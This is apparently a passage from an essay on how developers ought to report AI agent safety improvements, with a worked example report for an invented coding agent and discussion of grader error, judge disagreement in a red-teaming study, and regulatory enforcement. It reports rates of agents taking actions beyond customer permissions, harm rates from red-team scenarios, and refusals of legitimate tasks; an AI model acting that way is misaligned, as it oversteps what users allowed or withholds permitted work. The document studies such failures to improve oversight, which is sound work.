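*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is closer to a reporting checklist like CONSORT, but its first version covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST announced another draft on November 24, about uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves people's ability to do a task. Comments are open until February 22. None of these documents focuses on whether a new version of an agent causes harm less often than the old one.

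### "Version B is 90% safer", rewritten

The full report below is for the invented coding agent. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Event | An action beyond the permissions the customer gave, whether or not it did damage. The company fixed this definition before the test. |
| Unit | One episode, from the instruction to the end of the agent's work |
| Version | B, as built on November 1, with the instructions and tools customers will get. The results don't cover later updates. |
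| Comparator | Version A, which customers use now, rerun in the same week with the same tools, permissions and grader |
| Counts | A: 30 events in 10,000 episodes. B: 3 in 10,000. The grader reached a verdict on every episode. |
| Event rates | A: 30 per 10,000 (20 to 43). B: 3 per 10,000 (0.6 to 8.8). |
| Relative reduction | 90% (68% to 98%) |
| Absolute reduction | 27 per 10,000 episodes (16 to 40) |
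| Clustering | A separate random sample of tasks for each version, with one episode per task and no shared templates or projects, so the intervals need no adjustment |
| Grader error | People checked every flag and removed the false ones. The grader caught 45 of 50 planted events, or 90% (78% to 97%). |
| Task success | Completed without an event: A 80%, B 81%. Legitimate tasks refused: A 0.1%, B 0.5%. |
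| Test conditions | Tasks drawn at random from customers' recent work and replayed in a sandbox with imitation services. Nobody tried to attack the agent. |
| Expected events | B: about 6,000 a month (1,200 to 17,500) at the planned 20 million episodes. A: about 3,000 a month at the current 1 million. |

If the grader also misses 10% of events in use, the forecast for B rises to about 6,700 a month. The relative reduction stays at 90% only if the grader catches the same share of both versions' events, so the company should test this by planting events in transcripts from each version.

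The public version could be:

> In tests on 10,000 ordinary coding tasks each, version A took 30 actions that customers had not allowed and version B took 3, a reduction of 90% (95% interval 68% to 98%). We expect customers to use B about 20 times as much, so the total number of these actions could rise from about 3,000 to 6,000 a month. We did not test deliberate attacks.

### Objections to reporting standards

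Some of these rules are expensive to follow. Publishing counts that the company already has costs almost nothing, but rerunning version A roughly doubles the computing bill, and someone has to plant events and read the flags. A demanding standard could also discourage small developers from testing or from publishing what they find. However, none of the rules requires a large test, so a developer that can afford only 300 episodes can report them with a wide interval. It makes sense to require the full table only when a developer advertises an improvement or a regulator relies on one.

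A more serious worry is false precision. An interval of 68% to 98% covers only chance variation in the counts, but readers may take it for the full uncertainty. *X-AgentRed* (2026), a method for finding harmful failures in personal agents, had two models judge the same scenarios.

| Agent tested | Harm rate, judged by Opus 5 | Harm rate, judged by GPT-5.6 | Both judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.0% | 23.6% | 19.6% |
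| GLM-5.2 | 52.8% | 39.6% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 28.8% | 22.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.4% | 19.6% | 7.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm 2.8 times as often as Claude Opus 4.8 when Opus 5 was the judge, but only 1.2 times as often when GPT-5.6 was the judge. The percentages suggest about 250 scenarios per agent, which would give one judge's figure of 46.0% an interval of roughly 40% to 52%, far from the other judge's 23.6%. Omitting the interval would make the 46.0% look even more certain. It is better to report the interval with a second grader's result, and to keep sampling uncertainty separate from disagreement between graders.

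Developers may also object that detailed results could help attackers. A table could show them which category of attack works best, and the prompts themselves could be dangerous. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party. This addresses most of the objection if the third party checks the figures and states what it checked. Total counts and intervals are rarely dangerous, so developers should usually publish them.

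Governments can also keep their testing standards secret. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models without disclosing the document or its metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model that passes has met a demanding standard.

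The strongest objection is that medical researchers often ignore reporting rules. CONSORT has long recommended giving both absolute and relative effects, but Hall and colleagues cite reviews in which only 8% to 20% of trials did so. The 8% comes from *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* (Rombach, Knight and colleagues, 2020), which reviewed 200 trials published in January 2019. Of the 198 that reported an analysis, 16 gave both effects with confidence intervals, and 75 gave only a p-value, with no measure of how large the effect was.

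Endorsing CONSORT clearly doesn't ensure that authors follow it, but it may still improve reporting. Hopewell and colleagues report that trials tend to be better reported in journals that endorse it. Rombach and colleagues found that trials in higher-impact journals were more likely to give at least one effect measure. However, either pattern could arise because stricter journals attract better researchers.

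Rombach and colleagues argue that journals should either push harder for both effect measures to be reported or relax the requirement. They note that the event rate in each group, together with one effect measure, can fully describe the effect. For learning agents, an even simpler minimum would be four numbers, the event count and exposure for each version. An editor can check for those in a minute, but a 22-field template would take longer.

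### What journals, regulators and auditors could enforce

Journals and conferences could refuse to publish any percentage reduction without event counts and exposures, and ask for a registered plan whenever a paper calls its result confirmatory. This would improve the research literature but wouldn't affect system cards, which developers publish themselves.

European drug companies can't just call a product "well tolerated" on its label, because regulators approve the wording. An AI regulator could similarly forbid comparative safety claims that don't include counts, and require companies to run a new test after each major update or explain why they didn't. It could also require them to report exposure each month along with incidents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires evaluations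 to show that their results are reproducible and apply to real-world conditions. However, developers can choose whether to sign the code.

Auditors could check things that readers can't. With access to the transcripts, they could recount the events, plant extra ones to measure the grader's sensitivity, and compare the published analysis with the registered plan. They could also run tasks that the developer has never seen. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a US programme that grades models in selected areas on data that NIST supplies exclusively. If an auditor's fresh tasks produced an event rate well above the published one, the developer would have to explain the difference before advertising the improvement.
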